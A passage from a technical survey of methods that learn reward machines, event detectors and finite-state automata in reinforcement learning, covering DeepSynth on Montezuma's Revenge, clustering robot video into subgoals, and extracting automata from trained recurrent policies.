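The danger zone in pick-and-drop shows how this can matter. The task's 12 solutions fit a machine with three states ($2! \times 3! = 12$), so entering the zone probably moves the machine into a state of its own, where the expert acts differently from then on. If each entry only incurred a penalty instead, the expert would still walk around the zone, but a history that crossed it would end in the same machine state as one that didn't. No negative example would separate the danger cells from ordinary ones, so the solver could give them all the same symbol. No reward attached to that symbol could then explain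 the detour. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works with rewards that depend on the raw step. Such rewards would account for the detour, but the danger zone would no longer be an event in the automaton.

In one task from their 2025 experiments with simulated blocks, the expert had to stack blocks while avoiding a bad arrangement. It acted at random after finishing, because it had nothing more to gain, and also after reaching the bad arrangement, so its behaviour didn't distinguish success from failure.

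The same task shows why it is hard to learn about mistakes from an expert. Two automata remained at the end, and in the wrong one, reaching the bad arrangement partway through the task had no effect. To rule out that automaton, the learner needed an episode in which the expert reached the bad arrangement and then returned to an earlier one. The expert rarely makes that mistake, and once it has, it acts at random and is unlikely to return, so a million recorded episodes weren't enough.

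### From exact probabilities to recordings

The 2026 method takes the expert's exact action probabilities as given. A real learner would have to estimate them by counting, and detecting small differences takes a lot of data. If the expert turns right with probability 0.70 after one history and 0.72 after another, the learner needs about 4,100 recordings of each history before the gap is twice its standard error.

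Shehab and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, with the detector given. They treated two histories as different only if their estimated probabilities differed by more than a statistical confidence bound. Some pairs will pass this test by mistake, and a single incorrect negative example can leave no machine that satisfies all the conditions. They therefore used a MAX-SAT solver, which satisfies as many conditions as possible and drops the rest. The table shows how many machines remained for two block tasks, using episodes of 20 steps. In each task, the true machine accounts for two of the solutions because of renaming.

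| Recorded episodes | Stack: negative examples | Stack: solutions | Stack and avoid: negative examples | Stack and avoid: solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

An unknown detector would make the shortage of data worse. When the symbols are known, paths with the same sequence of symbols count as the same history, so the learner can pool their recordings. If entering room A twice in a row is no different from entering it once, the learner can pool even more. Without symbols, the learner doesn't know which paths belong together and has to estimate the probabilities for each path of cells separately. The 2026 paper leaves estimation from recordings to future work.

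The method also worked with real animals, though again with the symbols given. Limited to two machine states, it found a single machine from 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze, each 22 steps long. In this machine, the mice first head for the water and, after drinking, explore or go home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same behaviour, but the two-state limit meant the method couldn't have found a third mode.

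### What the method needs from the expert and the environment

Shehab and colleagues assume a known model of the environment, but the search makes little use of it. In 2025, they pointed out that finding the automaton requires neither the transition probabilities nor an optimal expert. Both matter only when the learner then calculates rewards. The same should hold with the detector unknown, since the lemma requires only that the expert's choices depend on its cell and machine state. The active search does require knowing which moves are possible, because it constructs paths that the expert could have taken.

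The assumption that nothing else affects the expert is harder to meet. If a guard on patrol takes shorter routes when tired, the solver has to represent tiredness as a machine state, which will look like progress in the task. The 2026 paper aims to recover only the memory that a task requires, not memory that makes up for things the agent can't see, but action probabilities alone don't separate the two.

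Scale is a bigger obstacle. The encoding gives every raw observation its own variables, so data about one cell doesn't help with its neighbours. In 2025, Shehab and colleagues also tried a simulated robot arm with two joints, dividing its angles and speeds into about 17.4 million states. They made the trained expert act the same way throughout each state, as if the arm were at its centre, which a human demonstrator wouldn't do. With four symbols, an unknown detector for this arm would need about 70 million variables, compared with 64 for the grid. Shehab and colleagues expect that going beyond small grids will require learning the detector from perceptual features, possibly using pretrained vision models.

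## Finding subgoals in images first and fitting the automaton afterwards

A solver that needs separate variables for every raw observation can't handle images. Two-stage methods avoid this problem by first finding candidate events in the images without using an automaton, then fitting an automaton to the resulting sequences of symbols. Each stage can use an existing tool, such as an image segmenter for the first and a SAT solver for the second. But the first stage fixes what counts as an event before any evidence about the task is available.

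### Touching an object as an event

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) treats contact with an object as an event. Its main example is the first screen of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down a ladder in the middle of the screen, jump onto a rope, climb down a second ladder on the right, jump over a skull and fetch a key, then open one of two doors. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and nothing before the key earns any points. The original deep Q-network, which played many other Atari games well, never scored in this one.

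The agent receives the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. DeepSynth's first stage works on the game's full image:

1. An off-the-shelf segmentation method divides the screen into objects.
2. Each object gets an arbitrary label. For readability, Hasanbeig and colleagues call them middle ladder, rope, right ladder, left ladder, key and door.
3. At each step, the detector outputs the label of any object whose pixels overlap the character's in one of the four frames.

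The method depends on two human decisions, although Hasanbeig and colleagues call it "fully-unsupervised". The first is the choice of segmenter. They assume that it finds suitable objects, and *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, places this choice outside its scope. The second is leaving the skull out of the alphabet, because touching it kills the character and so doesn't help the agent explore. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the game that the agent doesn't have.

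### From contacts to an automaton

Suppose the character touches the rope, the right ladder, the left ladder and the key, in that order. If we leave out the steps where it touches nothing, the trace has four symbols. A SAT solver looks for the smallest automaton that accepts the trace, starting with one state and adding more if it fails.

A single state with a loop for every symbol accepts any trace. Hyde and Santos ruled out such trivial machines with conflicting rewards, but DeepSynth's solver receives only sequences that occurred. DeepSynth therefore checks which pairs of consecutive symbols the automaton allows. With four symbols, the one-state automaton allows 16 pairs, of which the trace contains three. The algorithm forbids the other 13 and searches again, which produces a chain of five states.

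For long traces, the solver uses only the distinct three-symbol windows. If the resulting automaton rejects part of a trace, the algorithm adds that part and repeats the search. The running time then grows roughly linearly with trace length instead of exponentially.

Checking only pairs limits the automaton's memory. An automaton whose state is the last symbol it read, with a transition for every pair that occurred, accepts every trace and allows no other pairs, so it passes the check. The smallest solution therefore needs at most one state per symbol, plus one for the start. All 23 automata that Hasanbeig and colleagues listed in 2024 stay within this limit, and 17 reach it.

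The automaton for Montezuma's Revenge is one of the 17. It has seven states, one for the start and one for each object, while the true task needs six. Its states mostly record which object can follow which, rather than everything the agent has done. Checking longer sequences would let the automaton record more of that history, but the solver would take longer.

### Exploring with the automaton

Each automaton state has its own deep Q-network and store of up to 15,000 recent steps. When the character touches an object that changes the automaton's state, the new state's network takes over. Each network's estimates depend on those of the network that takes over next, so the reward for the door propagates back from the last network to the first. Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input, but it performed poorly.

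The agent's reward at each step is

$$r^T = \hat r + \mu\, r^i$$

where $\hat r$ is the game's own reward, $r^i$ is a bonus for exploring and $\mu$ sets the bonus's weight. In the 2019 version, the agent earned the bonus for each symbol that was new in the current episode. The 2024 version gives it for each automaton state that is new in the episode.

The automaton and the policy then grow together. Random play usually gets as far as the right ladder, which gives the first automaton. The bonus leads the agent back to the edge of what it has explored, where it eventually touches something new. The solver then adds a state, which gets a new network. The automaton gained the key and then the door this way. It also included a shortcut in which the character jumps to the rope without touching the middle ladder.

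Because each automaton contains the previous one, the agent can keep the networks it has already trained. Hyde and Santos had to reset their Q-values after every revision.

Hasanbeig and colleagues claimed in 2019 that the bonus cannot change the optimal policy because it is a form of reward shaping. But the proof they rely on requires that when the agent leaves a situation, it loses what it gained by entering. Their bonus is never deducted, so in principle an agent could prefer a longer route that touches more objects. The game's rewards are much larger than the bonus, which limits the problem in practice.

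### What DeepSynth achieved

Hasanbeig and colleagues compared DeepSynth with several other methods on the first screen. Among networks with memory, FeUdal took 100 million steps to open a door and an LSTM took 200 million. h-DQN, a two-level network from 2016, took 2 million. A plain deep Q-network, DeepSynth without its bonus, and Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2019 method for learning reward machines never scored.

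The reported figure for DeepSynth is 300,000, a reduction of "two orders of magnitude" from FeUdal and the LSTM but only about sevenfold from h-DQN. The unit is in some doubt because Hasanbeig and colleagues list the 300,000 under "episodes to convergence", while the other figures are in steps. An episode lasts many steps, so if that heading is right, DeepSynth was slower than h-DQN. They probably meant steps, given the size of the claimed reduction.

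It is also unclear whether Montezuma's Revenge requires the memory that an automaton provides. Its reward was cited in 2019 as an example of a non-Markovian reward, but the 2024 article acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is. Since the agent without a bonus never reached the key, the automaton seems to have helped here mainly by organising exploration.

The other experiments included seven crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent received the event labels. DeepSynth solved all seven, while a deep Q-network ran out of time on three. But the learned automata were often larger than necessary. For example, the task "wood, then craft table" needs three states, but the learned automaton had six. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know the task has to treat every object it touched before the reward as required.

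The extra states did not harm the policy, because it favored more direct routes over the detours once the reward had propagated back. But the extra states mislead readers, who can't tell from the automaton that the iron and the grass are irrelevant. MINT, which merges states instead of using a solver, did much worse, producing 49 states for a task on which DeepSynth produced six.

### Clusters of video frames as events

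Baert and colleagues apply the two-stage idea to video of a robot arm arranging blocks. They have no reward to guide exploration, so they extract events from expert demonstrations, assuming that these contain more frames of subgoals than of other situations. Each frame has 256 by 256 colour pixels, or nearly 200,000 numbers.

1. A camera in front of the table records the demonstrations, and the system crops each frame to the tabletop.
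2. ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, turns each frame into a feature vector.
3. The DBSCAN algorithm clusters the vectors. It looks for frames with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a distance $\epsilon$, links such frames when they are close together, and discards isolated frames as noise. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.
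4. The frame nearest each cluster's average becomes its prototype, a picture that a person can look at.
5. Each prototype defines one symbol, which is true whenever the current frame's features lie within a distance $\kappa$ of the prototype's.

The five tasks ran in robosuite, a robot simulator, with a Franka Panda arm. Baert and colleagues tuned all three settings separately for each task:

| Task | $\kappa$ | $\epsilon$ | Minimum neighbours | Demonstrations |
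|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 3.0 | 0.8 | 15 | 1 |
| Place two blocks | 1.9 | 1.0 | 20 | 2 |
| Build a three-block pyramid | 2.3 | 1.2 | 30 | 2 |
| Stack three blocks | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40 | 1 |
| Place three blocks | 1.9 | 1.7 | 110 | 6 |

The stacking tasks have only one demonstration, so subgoals can't be identified by their recurrence across demonstrations. The clusters must come from stretches of video in which the picture barely changes, probably because the blocks lie still while the arm fetches the next one. Clustering for the task of placing three blocks also depends on such stretches. Its six demonstrations cover the six possible orders, so each arrangement with one or two blocks in place occurs in only two of them. To reach 110 neighbours, an arrangement must stay in view for about 55 frames in each of those two recordings.

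The method detects situations that last. This suits recordings from a scripted expert, which Baert and colleagues used, although they describe them as "unstructured human demonstrations". It may suit real human demonstrations less well, because people hesitate in odd places and hurry through others.

### Building the reward machine from the order of the clusters

Each prototype supplies both a symbol and a machine state. The algorithm reads each demonstration as a sequence of symbols, starting in the initial state. Whenever the next symbol has no transition from the current state, the algorithm adds one that leads to that symbol's state.

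The machine for placing three blocks should have eight states, one for each set of blocks already in place, and 12 transitions. Six of the transitions go from one placed block to two, and each demonstration covers only one of them, so learning them all takes at least six demonstrations. Four blocks would need at least 12 demonstrations. If nobody demonstrated an order, the machine lacks a transition for it and stays in its current state.

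Baert and colleagues report that the method recovered the correct machine for all five tasks. Suitable settings therefore exist for each task, but someone who didn't know the correct machine might not be able to find them, because the minimum number of neighbours varied sevenfold between tasks. Baert and colleagues say that $\kappa$ should be small enough that no frame matches two prototypes, but they give no rule for choosing the clustering settings.

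A bigger limitation is that the machine state is always the last prototype the system recognised. This is enough for block tasks, because the table shows which blocks are already in place. It would fail on the coffee delivery task. If the hall were a cluster, the machine would be in the "hall" state both before and after the agent fetched the coffee, and walking to the office would count as success either way. Shehab and colleagues make the related criticism that, in earlier work that learns from demonstrations, the reward machine often serves mainly to shape the reward.

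### Training the robot on the learned machine

Baert and colleagues adapt their reward from *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, in which Camacho and colleagues (2021) built reward machines from demonstrations but defined the symbols by hand. If $d(u)$ is the number of transitions from machine state $u$ to the goal, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\delta'_r$ is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$ is

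$$\delta_r(u, u') = \delta'_r(u, u') + \gamma \cdot \gamma^{d(u')} - \gamma^{d(u)}$$

A move one stage closer to the goal gives $\gamma \cdot \gamma^{d-1} - \gamma^d = 0$. Staying put gives a small penalty, and moving away gives a larger one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and two stages to go, staying gives $0.729 - 0.81 = -0.081$, and moving back a stage gives about $-0.154$. The final move gives 1, so a perfect episode totals 1.

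The agent uses a camera above the table to choose one pixel to pick from and one to place at. As in DeepSynth, each machine state has its own Q-function. The placing network also receives an overhead picture of the next subgoal, which shows where the block should go.

Baert and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the agent using the learned machine with one given the correct machine and the exact position of every block. The two learned at a similar rate on most tasks, and both did better with two blocks than with three. On the three-block stack, the agent with the correct machine reached a higher reward. On the three-block placement, the agent with the learned machine put the blocks closer to their targets, but only because the other agent failed to learn the task in two of its ten runs.

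The reward is a poor test of whether the learned subgoals are right, because it comes from the learned machine. An agent that reached the wrong final arrangement would still earn 1 if the machine accepted it. The distance between the blocks and their true targets is a better test, and by that measure the agent with the learned machine did about as well as the agent with the correct one. Both agents used a machine, so the comparison doesn't show how much the machine helped.

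Even when the machine structure was correct, the detector sometimes failed. Some frames of correctly placed blocks didn't match their prototype closely enough, so the machine didn't advance, and the agent could get stuck in one state until the episode ended.

### Mistakes in the first stage

A first stage that ignores the task can go wrong in several ways:

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the automaton |
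|---|---|---|
| An object doesn't matter | the iron, when the task is "wood, then craft table" | extra states and routes |
| One event becomes two clusters | the same blocks with the arm in two positions | an extra stage, which an agent may skip |
| Two events become one cluster | "red block placed" and "green block placed" look alike | one state for two situations |
| A common pause becomes a subgoal | the arm always hovers before its first grasp | a stage that has nothing to do with the task |
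| A brief event gets no cluster | pressing a button takes three frames | a stage is missing |

Splitting one event into two can stop the automaton from advancing. Suppose every demonstration passes from the start to the first version of an arrangement, then to the second, then to the goal. If the agent's own frame matches only the second version, the automaton has no transition for it from the start, so it stays in the start state.

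A pause mistaken for a subgoal can block the agent completely. The robot's actions are whole pick-and-place moves, so if the system checks the table only between moves, it never detects the arm hovering. A machine that requires the hovering stage would then stay in its initial state forever. Raising the minimum number of neighbours removes short pauses, but also real subgoals that the expert passes through quickly.

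DeepSynth relies on contact, which avoids the trouble with pauses but merges events in a different way. Its detector reports that the character overlaps the ladder, whether the character is climbing up, climbing down or just passing in front of it. If the task depended on the difference, the solver could not recover it.

### What the second stage can repair

Some of these mistakes leave the sequences with more distinctions than the task needs. Given rewards and enough varied episodes, a second stage could merge the symbols that the rewards don't distinguish, which would group the iron with the empty cells and join the two halves of a split event. Neither DeepSynth nor Baert and colleagues' method does this. DeepSynth's solver uses only the order of contacts, and Baert and colleagues' method learns from successful demonstrations, from which it's impossible to tell whether skipping a stage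 would also have worked.

The second stage can't repair merged or missing events, because the information is lost before it starts. If the detector gives the door and the lava the same symbol, for example, no automaton can recover the distinction. A second stage that used rewards would detect a problem when identical sequences earned different rewards, but it couldn't fix this without going back to the images.

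Joint training can revise the detector while it learns the automaton. In Dewidar and Umili's fully learnable reward machine, the gradient from a wrong reward prediction updates both the detector and the transition matrices, so training can separate two observations that the detector had merged. Shehab and colleagues' method can also ignore a pause, because a stop that doesn't affect the expert's later choices produces no negative example. A clustering method would make the same stop a subgoal because the expert spends so much time there.

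A drawback of being able to revise symbols is that it also allows joint reasoning shortcuts. If the first stage is fixed, each symbol stays tied to one object or picture, whatever automaton is fitted afterwards. This makes mistakes easier to see, since a person can look at eight prototypes and notice that one shows a hovering arm.

Joint methods have also needed extra data, either rewards or the expert's exact action probabilities, and have worked only in small grids. None of these groups tested a staged and a joint method on the same task, so it is still unclear how often joint training corrects such mistakes.

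### Adding symbols when the automaton fails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From End-to-end to Step-by-step*, present A2RL, a method between the two that searches for new symbols when the automaton fails. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent sees raw images and may have to fetch a key, unlock a door and avoid lava. The agent gets a positive reward only at the goal.

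The agent starts with a small machine and a policy for each of its transitions. The longer it goes without a reward, the more likely it is to treat itself as stuck and move at random until it reaches a situation it recognises as an existing stage. The system clusters the frames from this random stretch into a new stage, trains a classifier to recognise it, and trains a policy to get from the new stage to the known one. The machine therefore grows backwards, so if the agent can already reach the goal through an open door, the next stage it learns may be "holding the key in front of a locked door".

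A2RL's clustering uses the neighbouring stage as well as the image, so it groups frames partly by what they lead to. This should filter out objects that lead nowhere, which DeepSynth's detector keeps. But the update only adds stages and transitions and can't split or merge existing stages, so an early mistake can persist. The image also includes the agent's inventory, which shows whether the agent has the key, so the automaton doesn't have to track this.

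Wang and colleagues trained the agent on three levels of increasing difficulty. Its reward dropped at the start of each new level and recovered as the agent found new stages. Ordinary reinforcement learning and RUDDER, a method designed for delayed rewards, didn't converge on the hardest levels. In a simpler taxi game, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, ordinary reinforcement learning reached the same final reward but took longer.

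The learned stages carried over only partly to new maps. After training on random maps, the agent completed some subtasks on many of the 50 unseen maps but finished the whole task on fewer than 10%. With further training on each new map, it usually converged within 50,000 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning didn't converge at all.

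## Extracting events and an automaton from a trained recurrent policy

Most of the methods so far learn symbols and an automaton so that a policy can use them. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead trained an ordinary recurrent policy on Atari images first, without any automaton, and then converted its memory and image features into discrete codes. The codes form an automaton that outputs actions instead of rewards.

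### Making a trained network discrete

A recurrent policy has three parts. A convolutional network turns the image into a vector of features, a recurrent unit combines the features with a memory vector, and an output layer turns the new memory into action probabilities. Koul and colleagues make the features and the memory discrete after training:

1. Train the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then run it and record the features and the memory at every step.
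2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memory. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here each unit of the compressed version, the bottleneck, can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that it passes on the reconstructions instead of the originals. Koul and colleagues call the result a Moore machine network.
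4. If the score drops, fine-tune the network until its action probabilities match those of the original policy.
5. Run the network again and record the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action at each step. These records fill a table with a row for each memory code and a column for each observation code.
6. Minimise the table.

The part of the network that turns an image into an observation code is an event detector, although its symbols have no names.

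Rounding to three values gives no useful gradient, so training skips the rounding step when computing gradients. An ordinary tanh unit also rarely settles at 0, because the function is steep there. Koul and colleagues instead use $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which has a slope of zero at $x = 0$.

Inserting the autoencoders matters because it leaves the code as the only memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot task that requires two bits of memory, enough to distinguish four cases. A discrete code read off a network that also kept its continuous memory held only 1.06 bits, and the rest of the history was in the continuous memory.

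### A table before and after minimisation

Suppose an agent in a corridor has to fetch coffee from the left end and take it to the office at the right end. The extracted table might have four memory codes and three observation codes, two of them for the hall:

| Memory code | Action | Hall (code 1) | Hall (code 2) | Coffee tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | left | m2 | m1 | m3 |
| m2 | left | m1 | m2 | m3 |
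| m3 | right | m4 | m4 | m3 |
| m4 | right | m3 | m4 | m3 |

The codes m1 and m2 have the same action, and every observation takes both of them to the same group, so they merge. The same is true of m3 and m4. The two hall columns are then identical and merge too:

| Memory state | Action | Hall | Coffee tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (m1, m2) | left | A | B |
| B (m3, m4) | right | B | B |

### Tests with known machines

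Koul and colleagues first used environments whose smallest machine they knew. In Mode Counter, the environment switches between four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current one. In the Amnesia version the current observation reveals the mode, in Blind only the number of elapsed steps does, and Tracker requires both. They tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each:

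| Version | States before | Codes before | States after | Codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 5–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–13 | 6–8 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Eleven of the twelve runs gave the exact smallest machine and a perfect score. The other, a Tracker run with 98% accuracy, ended with 50 states. (One Blind run lists 5 states before minimisation and 10 after, which must be a misprint.)

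Koul and colleagues also trained policies to accept or reject strings from the seven Tomita languages. The extracted machines had 13 to 518 states before minimisation, and 11 of 14 had the correct number afterwards. The paper mentions only the sixth language as a failure, but its results also show 115 states for the fifth language with the smaller bottleneck, while the larger bottleneck gave the correct 4.

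These tests are favourable because, unlike in most tasks, the correct action reveals the hidden state directly. A perfect policy in Mode Counter has to track the mode, so the machine extracted from it is also a model of the environment.

### Six Atari games

The Atari policies received 80 by 80 grey images and had a memory of 32 numbers. Nobody knew the true machines. The ranges cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

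| Game | Original score | Discrete score | States before | States after | Codes before | Codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 371–374 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 | 27–30 |
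| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 | 27–35 |

Minimisation itself never changed the score. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the autoencoders, which reconstructed rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the discrete network didn't.

Koul and colleagues drew conclusions about memory from the minimal machines. In Pong, the next state depended only on the observation code, so the policy seemed to need no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation code, so those policies ignored the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step.

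### What minimisation hid

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, went back to the machines as they were before minimisation. They looked for decision points, meaning states where the next state depends on the observation. To test whether a decision point mattered, they removed its branches one at a time, starting with the rarest, and sent the policy down the most common branch instead. If the score held up, the branch stayed out. These are the results for the smaller of their two bottleneck sizes:

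| Environment | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in the minimal machine | Decision points in the minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| SeaQuest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
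| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 |

Before minimisation, the Pong machine had no decision points, so it ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions from memory. After minimisation, every state was a decision point and the policy appeared to rely on the screen alone. The two machines play identically but lead to opposite conclusions about how the policy uses memory.

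Danesh and colleagues explain that minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour but ignores meaning, so it merges states that a person would keep apart. Blank cells in the table probably contribute. The Pong table has 383 rows and 369 columns, or about 141,000 cells, and a deterministic game that unfolds the same way each time fills only a few hundred. The algorithm can merge two rows that have the same action and no filled column in common, because they can't contradict each other. The number of observation codes fits this explanation. If the observation alone determines which of three states comes next, a complete table has only three different columns. Koul and colleagues' three-state machines had 10 to 12 observation codes, so some columns must have differed only in their blanks.

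The smallest machine is unique for complete data but not for data with blanks. Li and colleagues formalize the problem by calling two histories compatible if no continuation that can follow both would require different actions. One history can be compatible with two others that conflict with each other, and the choice of which pair to merge is then arbitrary.

A Pong run with larger bottlenecks did have a real branch. At the start of each round, the policy entered one of three loops, depending on tiny differences in the image. The ball started in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. The policy still won every point when it was forced to use one loop throughout.

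All seven Atari policies kept their scores when every decision point was removed. Danesh and colleagues got the same result for policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could work. Observations mattered in the control tasks, which start from random positions. The CartPole policy, for instance, switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. The approach failed on randomised Atari games, where different episodes went through mostly different states.

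### Later extraction methods

Most later work uses extraction to check policies against a known model. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, inserted a bottleneck into the policy's memory, extracted an automaton, and combined it with a model of the environment. A model checker then tested whether the combination satisfied a separate temporal-logic specification. If it didn't, they retrained the network on counterexamples when the policy's actions in the critical states were nearly random, and enlarged the bottleneck otherwise.

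Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Koul and colleagues' bottleneck because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, memory updates can't be random, and the gradient is biased. They instead train a second network to imitate the policy, with a softmax over a chosen number of memory states. On seven planning problems with up to 520,000 environment states, automata with three memory states scored close to the original policies. On one problem, the automaton's success rate was 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the policy. The automata beat a leading planning program on five of the seven problems.

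The extraction lost more performance when one policy had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one such family, the gap grew as the policy improved. A copy of the second network with continuous memory showed no gap, so restricting the memory to a few states caused the loss.

Both methods start from a finite list of observations, so they recover the memory but not the event detector. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) instead starts from a policy whose modes are already discrete and applies Koul and colleagues' method to its observations.

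Koul and colleagues couldn't train a good discrete network for Atari from scratch, but later robot policies learn discrete memory during training. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), discrete memory generalised better than continuous memory. Li and colleagues found that learning discrete memory became less reliable as the delay between seeing a cue and using it grew. With image input and their longest delay, training succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and in 13 of 16 when they added the objective of predicting the expert's future actions.

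### The policy's automaton and the task's automaton

Carr and colleagues need a separate specification because the extracted automaton contains no record of what the task requires. The difference shows in which histories each automaton can merge. The smallest automaton for the task merges $h$ and $h'$ under the Nerode relation, which compares rewards. The smallest automaton for the policy compares the policy's action probabilities $\pi$ instead, so it merges them if

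$$\pi(hw) = \pi(h'w) \text{ for every sequence } w.$$

Neither condition implies the other. In Pong, odd and even rounds have the same value, but the policy acts differently in them, so its automaton has separate states for odd and even rounds that reflect a habit of the policy.

The policy's automaton can also leave out parts of the task. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent that always fetches the coffee first needs only three of the task's four states in its automaton. If a policy never goes near the lava, its automaton has no state for having touched the lava. The one-state machine for Freeway does not represent cars, although the game is about crossing traffic.

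Even an expert's automaton leaves out facts that don't affect the expert's actions. Li and colleagues had a robot arm handle an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changed how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose, and the trained policy's memory held at most 0.04 bits of information about the mass.

The same problem limits what can be inferred from an expert's choices. Shehab and colleagues assumed an expert that takes each possible path some of the time, but a trained policy in a deterministic game takes only one path.

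### Using the extracted automaton as a hypothesis about the task

An extracted automaton is more likely to reflect the task if the policy performs well when the environment changes between episodes, for example in its layout or starting position. The policy then can't succeed by repeating a memorised route, so its decision points have to depend on something relevant. Pruning can then remove the branches that don't affect the score.

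Another check is to compare several policies, because their habits should vary but the requirements of the task should not. The machines extracted for Bowling fail this check. Koul and colleagues' minimal machines had 24 to 33 states and one observation code, while those of Danesh and colleagues had 4 or 5 states and 12 to 19 codes, yet both sets scored 60.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging comparison in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They built one automaton from logs of four language models doing customer-service tasks, and it could replay each model's logs without a mismatch. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the model does. However, because the automaton was built from all four models' logs, it probably contained nearly every transition needed to replay them. Building it from one model's logs and replaying the other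 three models' logs would be a stronger test.

The most direct test would be to attach the recorded rewards to the extracted automaton and run a different, more exploratory policy through it. Reward conflicts like those in Hyde and Santos's search would show where the automaton is missing something the task depends on. Neither Koul and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues tried this.

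## Whether the learned events match features of the task

Reward conflicts can show that an automaton is missing something, but not what its symbols refer to. Suppose a learned automaton advances on "symbol 4". Someone looks at a few frames with that symbol, sees the agent at the door in each, and labels the symbol "door". The label may still be wrong for other frames, and a high reward is poor evidence that it is right.

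### The door or the corner of the grid

An agent can earn full reward with a wrong detector if the detector swaps two required items, or if its errors and those of a learned automaton combine in a joint reasoning shortcut. A simpler mistake is possible when the map is fixed. In the image version of Umili and colleagues' grid world, the items stay in the same cells, so a network can tell the pictures apart by the agent's position alone. If it outputs "door" whenever the agent is in the cell at (1, 3), it predicts every reward and supports a perfect policy, whether or not it can recognise a door.

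In the map version, the agent receives only its coordinates, which don't change when someone moves the door. No detector can learn to recognise the door from them, so the symbol can only mean a cell. The same is true in Hyde and Santos's office, in Shehab and colleagues' 4×4 grid, and in Krug and Neider's office, where the learned guards are ranges of coordinates. This makes no difference if the map never changes, but a reader who takes "door" literally will expect the machine to work on other maps.

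### Matching symbols to true events

Checking a detector requires some frames with true labels, which don't have to be used in training. A simulator can supply the labels, and without a simulator, a person can label a few hundred frames.

The learned symbols are numbered arbitrarily, so the evaluator first pairs each one with a true event. Five symbols allow $5! = 120$ one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, which matters for larger alphabets. Bortolotti and colleagues use it to maximize the correlation between learned and true concepts.

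Here is an invented example for the task "visit the pickaxe, then the door, and never touch the lava". The table is a confusion matrix for 1,000 labelled frames. Each row is a true event, and each column counts how often the detector output that symbol:

| True event | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 5 | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 4 | 0 | 588 | 6 | 2 | 600 |
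| pickaxe | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| gem | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| door | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| lava | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 100 |

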